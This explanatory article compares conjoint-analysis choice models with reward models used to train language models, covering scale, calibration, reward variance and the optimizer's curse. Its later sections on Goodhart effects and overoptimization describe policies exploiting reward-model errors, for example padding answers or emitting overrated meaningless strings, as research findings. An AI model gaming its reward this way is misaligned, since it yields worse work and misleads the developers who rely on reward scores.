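Suppose everyone's utility for a Visa card is one point higher than for a MasterCard. The logit formula then gives each person a 73 percent chance of choosing the Visa. If an analyst multiplies all the utilities by three, the gap grows to three points and the probability to 95 percent, but the model still predicts a Visa for everyone. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes which option comes first, so the hit rate stays the same. Pairwise accuracy also stays the same, because it depends only on which response gets the higher reward.

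Hit rates depend on how erratic people's choices actually are, but a model's scale represents only how erratic those choices are under the model.

Share error does depend on the model's scale if the simulator averages probabilities. If 73 percent of people choose the Visa in a holdout task, the model with the one-point gap has no share error and the model with the three-point gap is off by 22 points. However, the observed share comes from the same survey, so it can't show whether people would choose differently at a bank. If only 60 percent would pick the Visa there, the model that had no error on the holdout is off by 13 points.

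The size of a preference also matters when one choice has to serve many situations. Suppose two programs for controlling a robot have these invented success rates:

| Task | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 60% | 50% |
| Stack two blocks | 60% | 50% |
| Pour water | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 43% | 63% |

An evaluator could rank the programs correctly on every task without showing that B is better overall, because A wins two of the three tasks. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) proves that even a perfect score cannot by itself guarantee a good choice of program if the score is based only on comparisons within tasks, as pairwise accuracy is. On the results for WorldGym, a simulated environment for testing robots, a perfect score on one such measure would still allow a loss of up to 52 percentage points.

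### How scale changes prices

Many conjoint results don't depend on scale. If a feature has a part-worth of 1.0 and each extra dollar of price lowers utility by 0.02, the feature is worth $50 to the buyer. Doubling both numbers gives 2.0 / 0.04, which is still $50. But the price a company should charge does depend on scale.

Imagine two firms with equally attractive products and the same cost per unit, c, in a market where everyone buys one or the other. Let η be the price coefficient, the utility that a buyer loses for each extra dollar, and let P be the fraction of buyers who choose the first firm at price p. If the firm raises its price by a dollar, it earns an extra dollar from each of its customers, a gain of P per buyer in the market. In the logit model it also loses ηP(1 − P) of the buyers, each worth p − c. The best price is where the gain equals the loss:

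P = (p − c) × ηP(1 − P), so p − c = 1 / [η(1 − P)]

Because the firms are identical, they end up with the same price and half the market each. Putting P = ½ into the formula gives

equilibrium markup = 2 / η

Doubling every utility in a model leaves its hit rate unchanged on any set of holdout tasks, but it can change the prices the model predicts. If doubling raises the price coefficient from 0.02 to 0.04, the amount each firm charges above cost falls from $100 to $50.

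To see why the price falls, suppose both firms charge $100 above cost and one considers cutting its price by $10. At 0.02, the cut raises its share from 50 to 55 percent but lowers its profit per buyer in the market from $50 to $49.50. At 0.04, the cut raises its share to 60 percent and its profit to about $54, so the firm cuts its price. Its rival responds, and both keep cutting until their markup reaches $50.

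Scale can also change which product a company should launch. *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) shows this with a simple model of competition. In the model, a larger group of buyers prefers one version of a product and a smaller group prefers another. An innovator picks a version first, a follower picks second, and then prices settle where neither firm gains by changing its price.

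When scale is low, buyers respond weakly to price, so two firms can sell the same version without driving the price down very far. The follower does best by copying the innovator and competing for the larger group. When scale is high, identical products lead to a price war, and the follower earns more by serving the smaller group. The two strategies are equally profitable at a cutoff between these cases. The innovator targets the larger group either way, so a wrong estimate of scale doesn't change its design, although it can still lead the company to expect the wrong price.

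Selove and Hauser (2010) had already warned about simulators that assume rivals won't react. In such a simulator, copying a competitor's product and charging slightly less may look like a good strategy, but it is a poor one if the competitor then cuts its own price. Even so, researchers have paid little attention to how scale affects strategy. Hauser and his co-authors reviewed 46 papers on conjoint methods that *Marketing Science* published between 2003 and 2018. Six dealt explicitly with scale or a related concept, and none discussed what it implies for pricing or product positioning.

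### The smartwatch experiment

Hauser and colleagues then tested whether ordinary decisions about how to run a survey could shift scale enough to matter. Their survey used smartwatches that varied in case color, face shape, band and price ($299 to $449). Each respondent answered 16 tasks with three watches each, plus two internal holdouts, and said whether they would really buy the watch they picked.

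The researchers showed some respondents realistic images and let them switch between views of the watch, while others read text descriptions with simple pictures. They also gave some respondents a reason to answer carefully, because one in 500 would receive a watch, cash or both, worth $500 in total, depending on their answers. The rest had the same chance of a cash prize that didn't depend on their answers.

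Three weeks later, in a task closer to shopping in a store, respondents saw all 12 possible watch designs at once, with randomly assigned prices, and could choose one or none. The delay was meant to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. The analysis covers the 1,044 people who completed both parts, about 260 for each version of the survey. The table shows the estimated scale relative to the basic text survey.

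| Version of the survey | Scale in the survey | Scale in the delayed task |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentive | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Text, incentive | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Realistic images, no incentive | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Realistic images, incentive | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The basic survey had the highest scale when people answered it and the lowest three weeks later. An analyst who took high scale as a sign of careful answers would have chosen the wrong survey. Short text descriptions are probably easy to answer consistently because a respondent can settle on a simple rule. Respondents would use the same rule on an internal holdout in the same format, so the holdout would support the inflated scale.

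Hit rates did identify the better survey. Compared with the basic version, realistic images with incentives raised the hit rate from 64 to 77 percent on the survey's own tasks, and from 24 to 39 percent on the delayed one, where guessing would get 7.7 percent. But they couldn't reveal that both surveys overstated scale, which would have affected the follower's decision. More people preferred silver watches than gold, so the innovator picks silver. These are the follower's profits per potential buyer, ignoring costs, at two scales on either side of the cutoff:

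| Scale | Follower also sells silver | Follower sells gold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $72.70 | $81.20 |
| 0.4 | $112.60 | $106.60 |

The follower should sell gold if the scale is above about 0.6 and copy the silver watch if it is below. The scale estimated from either survey's own tasks is above this cutoff. Adjusting to the delayed task puts the basic survey's scale below the cutoff and the best survey's almost exactly at it. If the true scale were 0.8, wrongly copying the silver watch would cost $8.50 per potential buyer, or about $100 million in a market of 11.9 million people, roughly the number of Apple Watches sold in 2016.

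Equilibrium prices also moved a lot. Across the scales that Hauser and colleagues considered typical, the innovator's price changed by $158. In a study of digital cameras by other researchers, raising the scale from 0.6 to 1.2 lowered the price from $275 to $195. In a study of student housing, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the rent from $1,500 to $1,180. These drops are proportionally smaller than in the two-firm example, probably in part because real buyers differ in their preferences. Someone who strongly prefers gold won't switch to silver for a small discount, however consistently they choose.

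The delayed task only approximates the market. It offered 12 watches at once while the survey offered three, and some of the drop in scale could come from people choosing more erratically from a longer list, as they may do in any setting. Hauser and colleagues accept that the true scale is unknown until a product is on sale, and they assume that the adjusted figure from the best survey is the most accurate. The evidence that scale depends on how it is measured is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 0.61 is the right value.

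### Tuning the exponent

Choice simulators have a setting for correcting scale. Sawtooth Software's *The Exponent (Scale Factor)* describes a number that multiplies all the part-worths before the program computes shares. For one respondent choosing among three products, it has this effect:

| Exponent | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.2% | 30.1% | 49.7% |
| 1.0 (no change) | 10.8% | 24.0% | 65.2% |
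| 2.0 | 2.4% | 11.6% | 86.0% |

Real buyers find products out of stock, get confused or don't care much, so market shares are usually flatter than simulated ones. Sawtooth Software's *Exponent Settings* describes a search tool that tries different exponents and keeps the one whose simulated shares are closest to the analyst's targets. Analysts who adjust the exponent typically end up between 0.3 and 0.8, and Sawtooth regards anything below about 0.2 as a sign of problems in the data. Rogers and Renken in effect used an exponent of 0.5 when they halved all the utilities in their comparison with store sales.

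The exponent can be tuned to a set of holdout answers. Sawtooth Software strongly recommends this for a ratings-based type of conjoint survey in its guide *Including Holdout Tasks in CVA Questionnaires*, because ratings may not give the utilities a suitable scale for predicting choices. In a choice-based survey, the estimation tasks already set the scale, and holdouts in the same format would mostly confirm it. In the smartwatch study, such holdouts would probably have left the exponent for the basic survey near 1.00, although the delayed task pointed to 0.35. Holdouts in a different format, answered by other people, are a better target, provided that the options differ in appeal.

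A simulator can be tuned to match actual market shares, but these don't exist for a new kind of product, and they reflect much more than people's preferences. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that A would beat B by 80 percent to 20 if every shop stocked both. A is missing from 19 percent of shops, where everyone buys B, so its real share is 65 percent. An exponent of 0.45 makes the simulated shares match, but it also cuts the price coefficient by more than half. Higher prices then look better in the simulator, even though shoppers are as sensitive to price as before.

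Sawtooth Software lists separate adjustments for distribution and for how many buyers know about a product, and an analyst should make those before changing the exponent. Sawtooth Software warns that multiplying each product's share by whatever factor makes it match the market can also distort price sensitivity. According to Hauser and colleagues, users almost always keep the scale from the survey.

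### Are reward models' probabilities right?

A reward model also implies a probability for each comparison, which researchers can check by measuring calibration. If a model is well calibrated, responses it gives a 70 percent chance of being preferred are preferred 70 percent of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. Researchers group comparisons by predicted probability, find the gap in each group between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives one response a 95 percent chance in each of 100 comparisons and is right in 73, the error is 22 points. Dividing all its rewards by three would remove nearly all of the error without changing its accuracy.

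In principle, then, accuracy and calibration are separate, but in recent tests they tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models on the first RewardBench:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM-32B | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM-RgFT-32B | 90.9% | 5.2% |

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They turned each model's scores for the four responses to a prompt into probabilities and compared those with how often each response was the correct one. Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. This relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for math and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's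 confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in math because one small slip can make an answer completely wrong. They left out the questions with several right answers, where the size of the gaps between a model's scores affects its benchmark result. Good calibration on this benchmark, like good accuracy, mostly concerns which response is correct, not how many readers would prefer it.

Developers can tune a reward model's scale much as marketers tune an exponent. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots. The researchers used half of a set of RM-Bench pairs to fit two numbers that convert the model's scores into probabilities. On the other half, the calibration error was below 3 percent. Accuracy also rose to 87 percent when they kept only the half of the pairs with the largest score gaps. But the pairs used for fitting and testing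 came from the same benchmark, so the test has the same weakness as tuning an exponent to internal holdouts.

Mistakes that cancel can produce a low calibration error, just as they can produce a low share error. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent probability to the item it scores higher in every comparison. People choose that item half the time on pairs of poems and 90 percent of the time on pairs of bug fixes. With equal numbers of each, the model is right 70 percent of the time and its calibration error is zero, although its score gaps are too large for poems and too small for bug fixes.

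### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In best-of-n, the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect which response is selected. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying the rewards by a positive constant leaves every selection unchanged. Size does matter when training a policy by reinforcement learning. Methods such as PPO make a response more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, with a bigger change the further the reward is from the average.

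Two reward models can both correctly rank the couplets about the goldfish above the looser poem and still train a policy at different speeds. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either poem and stores one adjustable number for each. Training changes a poem's number in proportion to the poem's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the first model gives the poems rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, this product is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the couplets. If the second gives them 1.76 and 1.74, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the policy learns 25 times more slowly at the start.

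Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze this effect using reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt. They average over responses that the policy itself is likely to write. Differences among responses it almost never produces hardly count. The paper proves three main results:

- The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training.
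- A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be an arbitrarily slow teacher, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one excellent response far above everything else.
- The best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to all others. It is useful for a policy that sometimes writes that response, but a policy that almost never does gets nearly identical rewards for everything and learns very little.

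The proofs of the last two results use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with real language models. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality, or the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the mix of training pairs from the policy (Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model) and from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Before training the policy, they put all the reward models on a common scale.

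| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

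The model with shrunken differences ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training directly on the gold reward. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gold reward leveled off sooner with imperfect models and sometimes fell.

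After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in the gold reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that accuracy generally hurts.

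A second experiment used four public reward models with scores between 65.4 and 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The model that raised the gold reward most varied with the policy being trained. The lowest-scoring model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own reward. Those increases didn't carry over to the gold reward because the model was too inaccurate, so a developer can't choose a reward model by variance alone.

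Variance at the start of training isn't a complete guide either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a case in which an accurate reward model gives a mediocre response a fairly high score. The policy soon produces that response almost every time, so the variance collapses and progress nearly stops. With a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score, the variance starts lower, but the policy moves directly to the best response.

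### Can developers restore the differences?

If every reward is too small by the same factor, the remedy is simple. Training aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL penalty, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant k gives

k × average reward − β × KL = k × [average reward − (β/k) × KL]

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on the best possible policy as halving β. A developer who doubles both the rewards and β gets the original policy back, and can also put the rewards on a standard scale before training. Developers can set β to whatever works best, unlike a company using a conjoint model, where the right exponent depends on how consistently buyers choose, which the company can't control.

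Multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't help when the rewards are compressed on only some prompts. Suppose the better response scores 0.5 higher for the goldfish poem but only 0.05 higher for a tax question, where a wrong answer could be costly. With β at 1 and a starting policy that is equally likely to write either response, the best policy writes the better poem 62 percent of the time and the better tax answer 51 percent. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the tax figure to 62 percent but the poem figure to 99 percent. Standard training of reward models doesn't prevent such mismatches. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that rewards on different prompts aren't guaranteed to share a scale.

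One popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adjusts rewards separately for each prompt. It has the policy write several responses, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) contrasts this with using the same standard deviation for every prompt, which can't adapt to a prompt where the rewards are unusually close together.

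GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can magnify errors along with small differences. With two responses, it turns any unequal rewards into +1 and −1. A working bug fix that scores four points above a broken one gets the same +1 as a poem that scores 0.02 above an equally good poem because of noise in the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that noise in the training updates can grow in inverse proportion to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of a policy's responses. Razin and colleagues doubt, partly because of noise, that larger rewards alone would help, and multiplying the rewards didn't change the pattern of results in their preliminary tests.

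Dividing by a standard deviation also cannot separate two good responses when a third is terrible. If a reward model gives three tax answers 1.01, 1.00 and −4.00, GRPO turns these into 0.709, 0.705 and −1.414. The policy learns to avoid the terrible answer but gets almost no push to favor the best answer over the second best. Razin and colleagues suggest that it might help to train the reward model to leave larger gaps between responses and to sample more responses per prompt so that small real differences stand out from the noise.

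## Why can an accurate model fail once its top-rated option is chosen?

A model still makes errors when its utilities or rewards are on the right scale. Those errors, even completely random ones, matter more once a company or an AI system chooses the option its model rates highest.

### How much of a predicted advantage is real?

Suppose a model's estimate of each option is the true value plus noise. Both follow a normal distribution, and the noise is independent of the true value. Let ρ be the correlation between estimates and true values. The model ranks two random options correctly when the difference between its estimates has the same sign as the difference between the true values. These differences also have a correlation of ρ, and the probability that they share a sign is

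pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

An option can get a high estimate because it is good or because the noise happened to favor it. On average, quality and noise contribute in proportion to their variances, so

real fraction of the predicted advantage = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise) = ρ²

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) relates accuracy to this fraction under the same assumptions but solves the relation numerically. The closed form for accuracy is a standard result for normal variables.

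| Pairwise accuracy | Real fraction of the predicted advantage (ρ²) | Gain compared with a perfect judge's (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At 75 percent accuracy, the noise in the model's estimates varies as much as the true values do. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of 16 responses appears to be 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50 above average. Half of that is noise, so the response's true value is on average only 1.25 above average, compared with 1.77 for the response a perfect judge would choose.

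Accuracy in this table means agreement with the true values, not with people's noisy answers. If one label in five were wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent would match only 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent of the labels. A developer who looked up 65 percent in the table would conclude that 21 percent of the predicted advantage was real, when the correct figure was 50 percent. If the raters and the model share a bias, such as one toward long answers, the measured accuracy is too high instead.

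With this kind of noise, choosing from more responses still yields a better one, even though the model overestimates its quality by more. The top-rated of 1,000 responses would be predicted to be 4.58 above average but would actually be 2.29 above.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. This is because an estimate that is too high is more likely to be the highest.

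They illustrate this with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The table gives the spacing and the disappointment in standard deviations of the noise. Its disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because the original paper understated most of them.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
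| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

With a gap of 1, the analyst usually picks the right product but still overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation. A production plan based on that forecast can therefore be wrong even when the choice of product was correct.

The gap between the top-rated option's predicted and actual performance also grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good options, it is about two standard deviations of the prediction error. The executives in Orme's construction-equipment study wanted to gain at least five points of market share, and they considered only one new machine. If they had simulated 30 equally good designs, with a typical error of two points in each predicted share, the best-looking design would have seemed about four points better than it was.

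Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. The analyst starts with an expectation of how good such options usually are and moves each estimate toward it, with a larger adjustment for noisier estimates. In the example with 75 percent accuracy, the adjustment halves every predicted advantage. When all the estimates are equally noisy, it corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. When some are noisier than others, it can change which option ranks first. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. Product A's estimate is 2.5 above average with a noise variance of 1, and product B's is 1.8 above average with a noise variance of 0.25. The adjusted figures are 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for A and 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 for B, so B is the better choice.

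Hierarchical Bayes already makes an adjustment like this when it moves an erratic respondent's part-worths toward the group average. However, it can only allow for kinds of error the model includes. If two features interact and the model omits the interaction, the estimates stay wrong however carefully the analyst adjusts for noise.

### Why the location of errors matters

Suppose a model ranks 100 options correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It misorders only the 99 pairs that include that option, out of 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950, so its pairwise accuracy is 98 percent. But anyone who takes its top-ranked option gets the worst one. If the model had instead put the best option last and ranked the rest correctly, its pairwise accuracy would be the same, but its top-ranked option would be the second best.

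Best-of-n picks the top-rated option from a sample, so the damage depends on the sample size. In this table, the true values run from 1 for the worst option to 100 for the best.

| Options drawn at random | Chance of choosing the worst | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 5 | 5% | 80.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 82.8 |
| 20 | 20% | 77.2 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0 |

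Up to about ten draws, selection helps because the draws usually don't include the overrated option, and the system picks well among the others. After that, each extra draw makes the result worse on average. By 50 draws, the system does no better than picking at random, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

In a conjoint study, the overrated option could be a combination of features that respondents rarely or never saw together. For example, a laptop's longest battery life and fastest charging might each have a part-worth of 1.0. Someone who can recharge in ten minutes benefits less from a long-lasting battery, so the two features together are worth only 1.2, but an additive model values them at 2.0. If the survey varies each feature independently over four levels, one laptop in 16 has both top levels, and only about one in eight two-product holdout tasks includes such a laptop.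 The model may still predict many of those choices correctly, so the mistake hardly lowers its hit rate. But an additive model always gives its highest utility to the product with the best level of every feature, so a search for the most attractive product will select that laptop unless cost rules it out.

Ren and Scott (2017), in *Adaptive Questionnaires for Direct Identification of Optimal Product Design*, argue that accurate part-worths are neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the most profitable design. They treat each possible set of part-worths as a point on a map and divide the map into regions, so that all points within a region have the same most profitable product. An estimate very close to the truth can fall just across a border and lead the company to build the wrong product, while an estimate far from the truth can fall in the same region and lead it to build the right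 one. In the extreme case where every design but one costs more than it could earn, the company doesn't need to know anything about buyers' preferences.

The regions are smallest where preferences are weak or answers are very noisy, so small errors there often change the recommended product. Ren and Scott point out that these mistakes also cost little profit, because all designs are about equally profitable when buyers barely distinguish between them.

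*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024), which Wen and colleagues cite, describes the same problem in reward learning. A model can fit its training data closely and still lead to high regret, which is the true value lost by optimizing the learned model instead of the true preferences. In the example with 100 options, choosing the model's top-rated option from the full set gives the largest possible regret, although the model misranks only 2 percent of the pairs. Regret can be high when training error is low because it depends on the few options the optimizer chooses, while training error is an average over the data.

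A shop that uses a model to decide which products to stock can face the same difficulty, even if the model fits its past sales perfectly. Sturt (2021), in *The Value of Robust Assortment Optimization Under Ranking-based Choice Models*, studies models in which each customer has a ranked list of products and buys the highest one on the shelf. So many rankings are possible that very different models can fit the same sales records. The usual practice is to pick one of these models and find the assortment with the highest predicted revenue.

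Sturt simulated shops that had tried selling only their most expensive product, then their two most expensive, and so on. When the usual method recommended a new assortment, Sturt calculated the best and worst revenue it could bring in under any model that fit the sales data. Compared with the best assortment the shop had already tried, the best case averaged a gain of 6.56 percent and the worst case a loss of 21.71 percent. The possible loss was larger than the possible gain for over 98 percent of these recommendations. These figures are limits, not forecasts, so the new assortment might still do well, but the sales data couldn't rule out a large loss.

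### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of this failure.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | The best of 16 responses looks 2.50 above average but is only 1.25 above |
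| Extremal | Selection reaches options for which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds | Longer answers were better in the training data, but a 5,000-word answer is worse |
| Causal | Someone changes a feature that accompanies quality without causing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds padding |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A product team whose bonus depends on simulated share adds features that appeal only to the simulator |

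A Bayesian adjustment deals fairly well with regressional effects. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, they appear only when someone optimizes hard enough to leave the range of ordinary options. The overrated laptop is an extremal effect caused by too simple a model. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a second source, in which the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, even if its readings are perfect in ordinary weather.

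### How the gold reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of the pairs, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a GPT-3-style policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or PPO.

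The small model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, leveled off and then often fell. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold reward well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as the number of responses, n, increases. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward is 0.99 for the best of 16 responses, peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data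 for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could gain more before its quality fell. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, probably because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

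Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will eventually produce answers that are much too long. The results of Wen and colleagues also suggest that random noise isn't the only cause, since some of their reward models didn't fit the relationship between accuracy and overoptimization that random noise would produce.

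The main limitation of the 2022 experiment is that the gold reward was a learned model, with the same general design as the models trained to imitate it. The experiment could therefore show the harm from imitating the gold reward imperfectly, but not the additional harm when raters' answers differ from what they want.

Later work found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses to those in a dataset. The PPO formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

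Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality, K the largest KL divergence the policy may have from its starting point, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average gain in true quality can't be much more than

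σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the policy further risks overoptimization and can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which responses are best. Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If pM is 1,000, K should be about 6.9 and the limit is 3.7σ. A thousand times as much data doubles the useful K to 13.8 but raises the limit only to 5.3σ.

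The proof assumes that the true values of different responses are independent, but in real text they aren't. Aouad and colleagues therefore checked the rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results, both for best-of-n and for a method that changes the policy's probabilities directly.

### Do limits on optimization solve the problem?

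Developers and companies can limit how far they optimize against the model. In the example with 100 options, a system that draws only ten still gets an average true value of 82.8, despite the model's serious error. Developers can draw fewer options (a small n), stop training early or add a KL penalty. A company can consider only a few products that it knows how to make.

These limits reduce the damage, but the developer has to know where to set them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In real use, developers don't see the gold reward, so they can't simply stop at its peak.

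Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine when a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving far from its starting point, can work. If the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, gradually weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit in their model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are less rare, a policy can get an enormous average reward while staying very close to its starting point and becoming no better.

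Suppose the starting policy writes a certain meaningless string once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above average. A policy that writes the string 1 percent of the time has an average reward about ten points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2. The KL penalty therefore hardly discourages this policy, although 99 percent of its responses are no better than before and the rest are useless. With even more extreme errors, higher scores can go with lower quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this happens among the top-scoring options if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values.

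Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two public reward models and found little sign of them. One of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 ordinary responses scores that were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for strings that this model would badly overrate. The highest-scoring string they found received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the starting policy was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting policy, more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so there could be strings that the model overrates more.

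If reward models' errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on quality, so that the features the reward model overrated also made responses worse. A KL penalty protects much less against this, because it measures how unusual a policy's responses are, not how bad they are. If the starting policy pads one answer in ten, a policy that pads every answer can have a KL divergence from it of only log 10 = 2.3, about the same as best-of-27 sampling. A penalty strong enough to prevent the padding would also prevent many useful changes.

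A short list of products limits the optimizer's curse. If five products are equally good, the one with the highest estimate looks better than it is by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 3.2 if there are 1,000 products. But a short list offers little protection if the model was used to make it. If an analyst uses the simulator to cut 1,000 designs to five, those five are already likely to be overrated. A list based on engineering and cost is safer, though it may leave out the best product.

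Another approach is to choose cautiously. Sturt's method picks the assortment whose worst-case revenue is highest across all models that fit past sales. Sales data from just two past assortments are sometimes enough to find a new one that is certain to earn more. But if a shop's past assortments were its most expensive product, its two most expensive and so on, Sturt proves that no new assortment can be guaranteed to beat the best of them. *PASTA* (2023) proposes another cautious method, because revenue estimates for rarely offered assortments often have large errors. The method doesn't need good data on every assortment, but the best one must have a chance of appearing in the data, so it can't include a product that no customer has ever been offered.

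## What happened when the resulting products and policies were tested?

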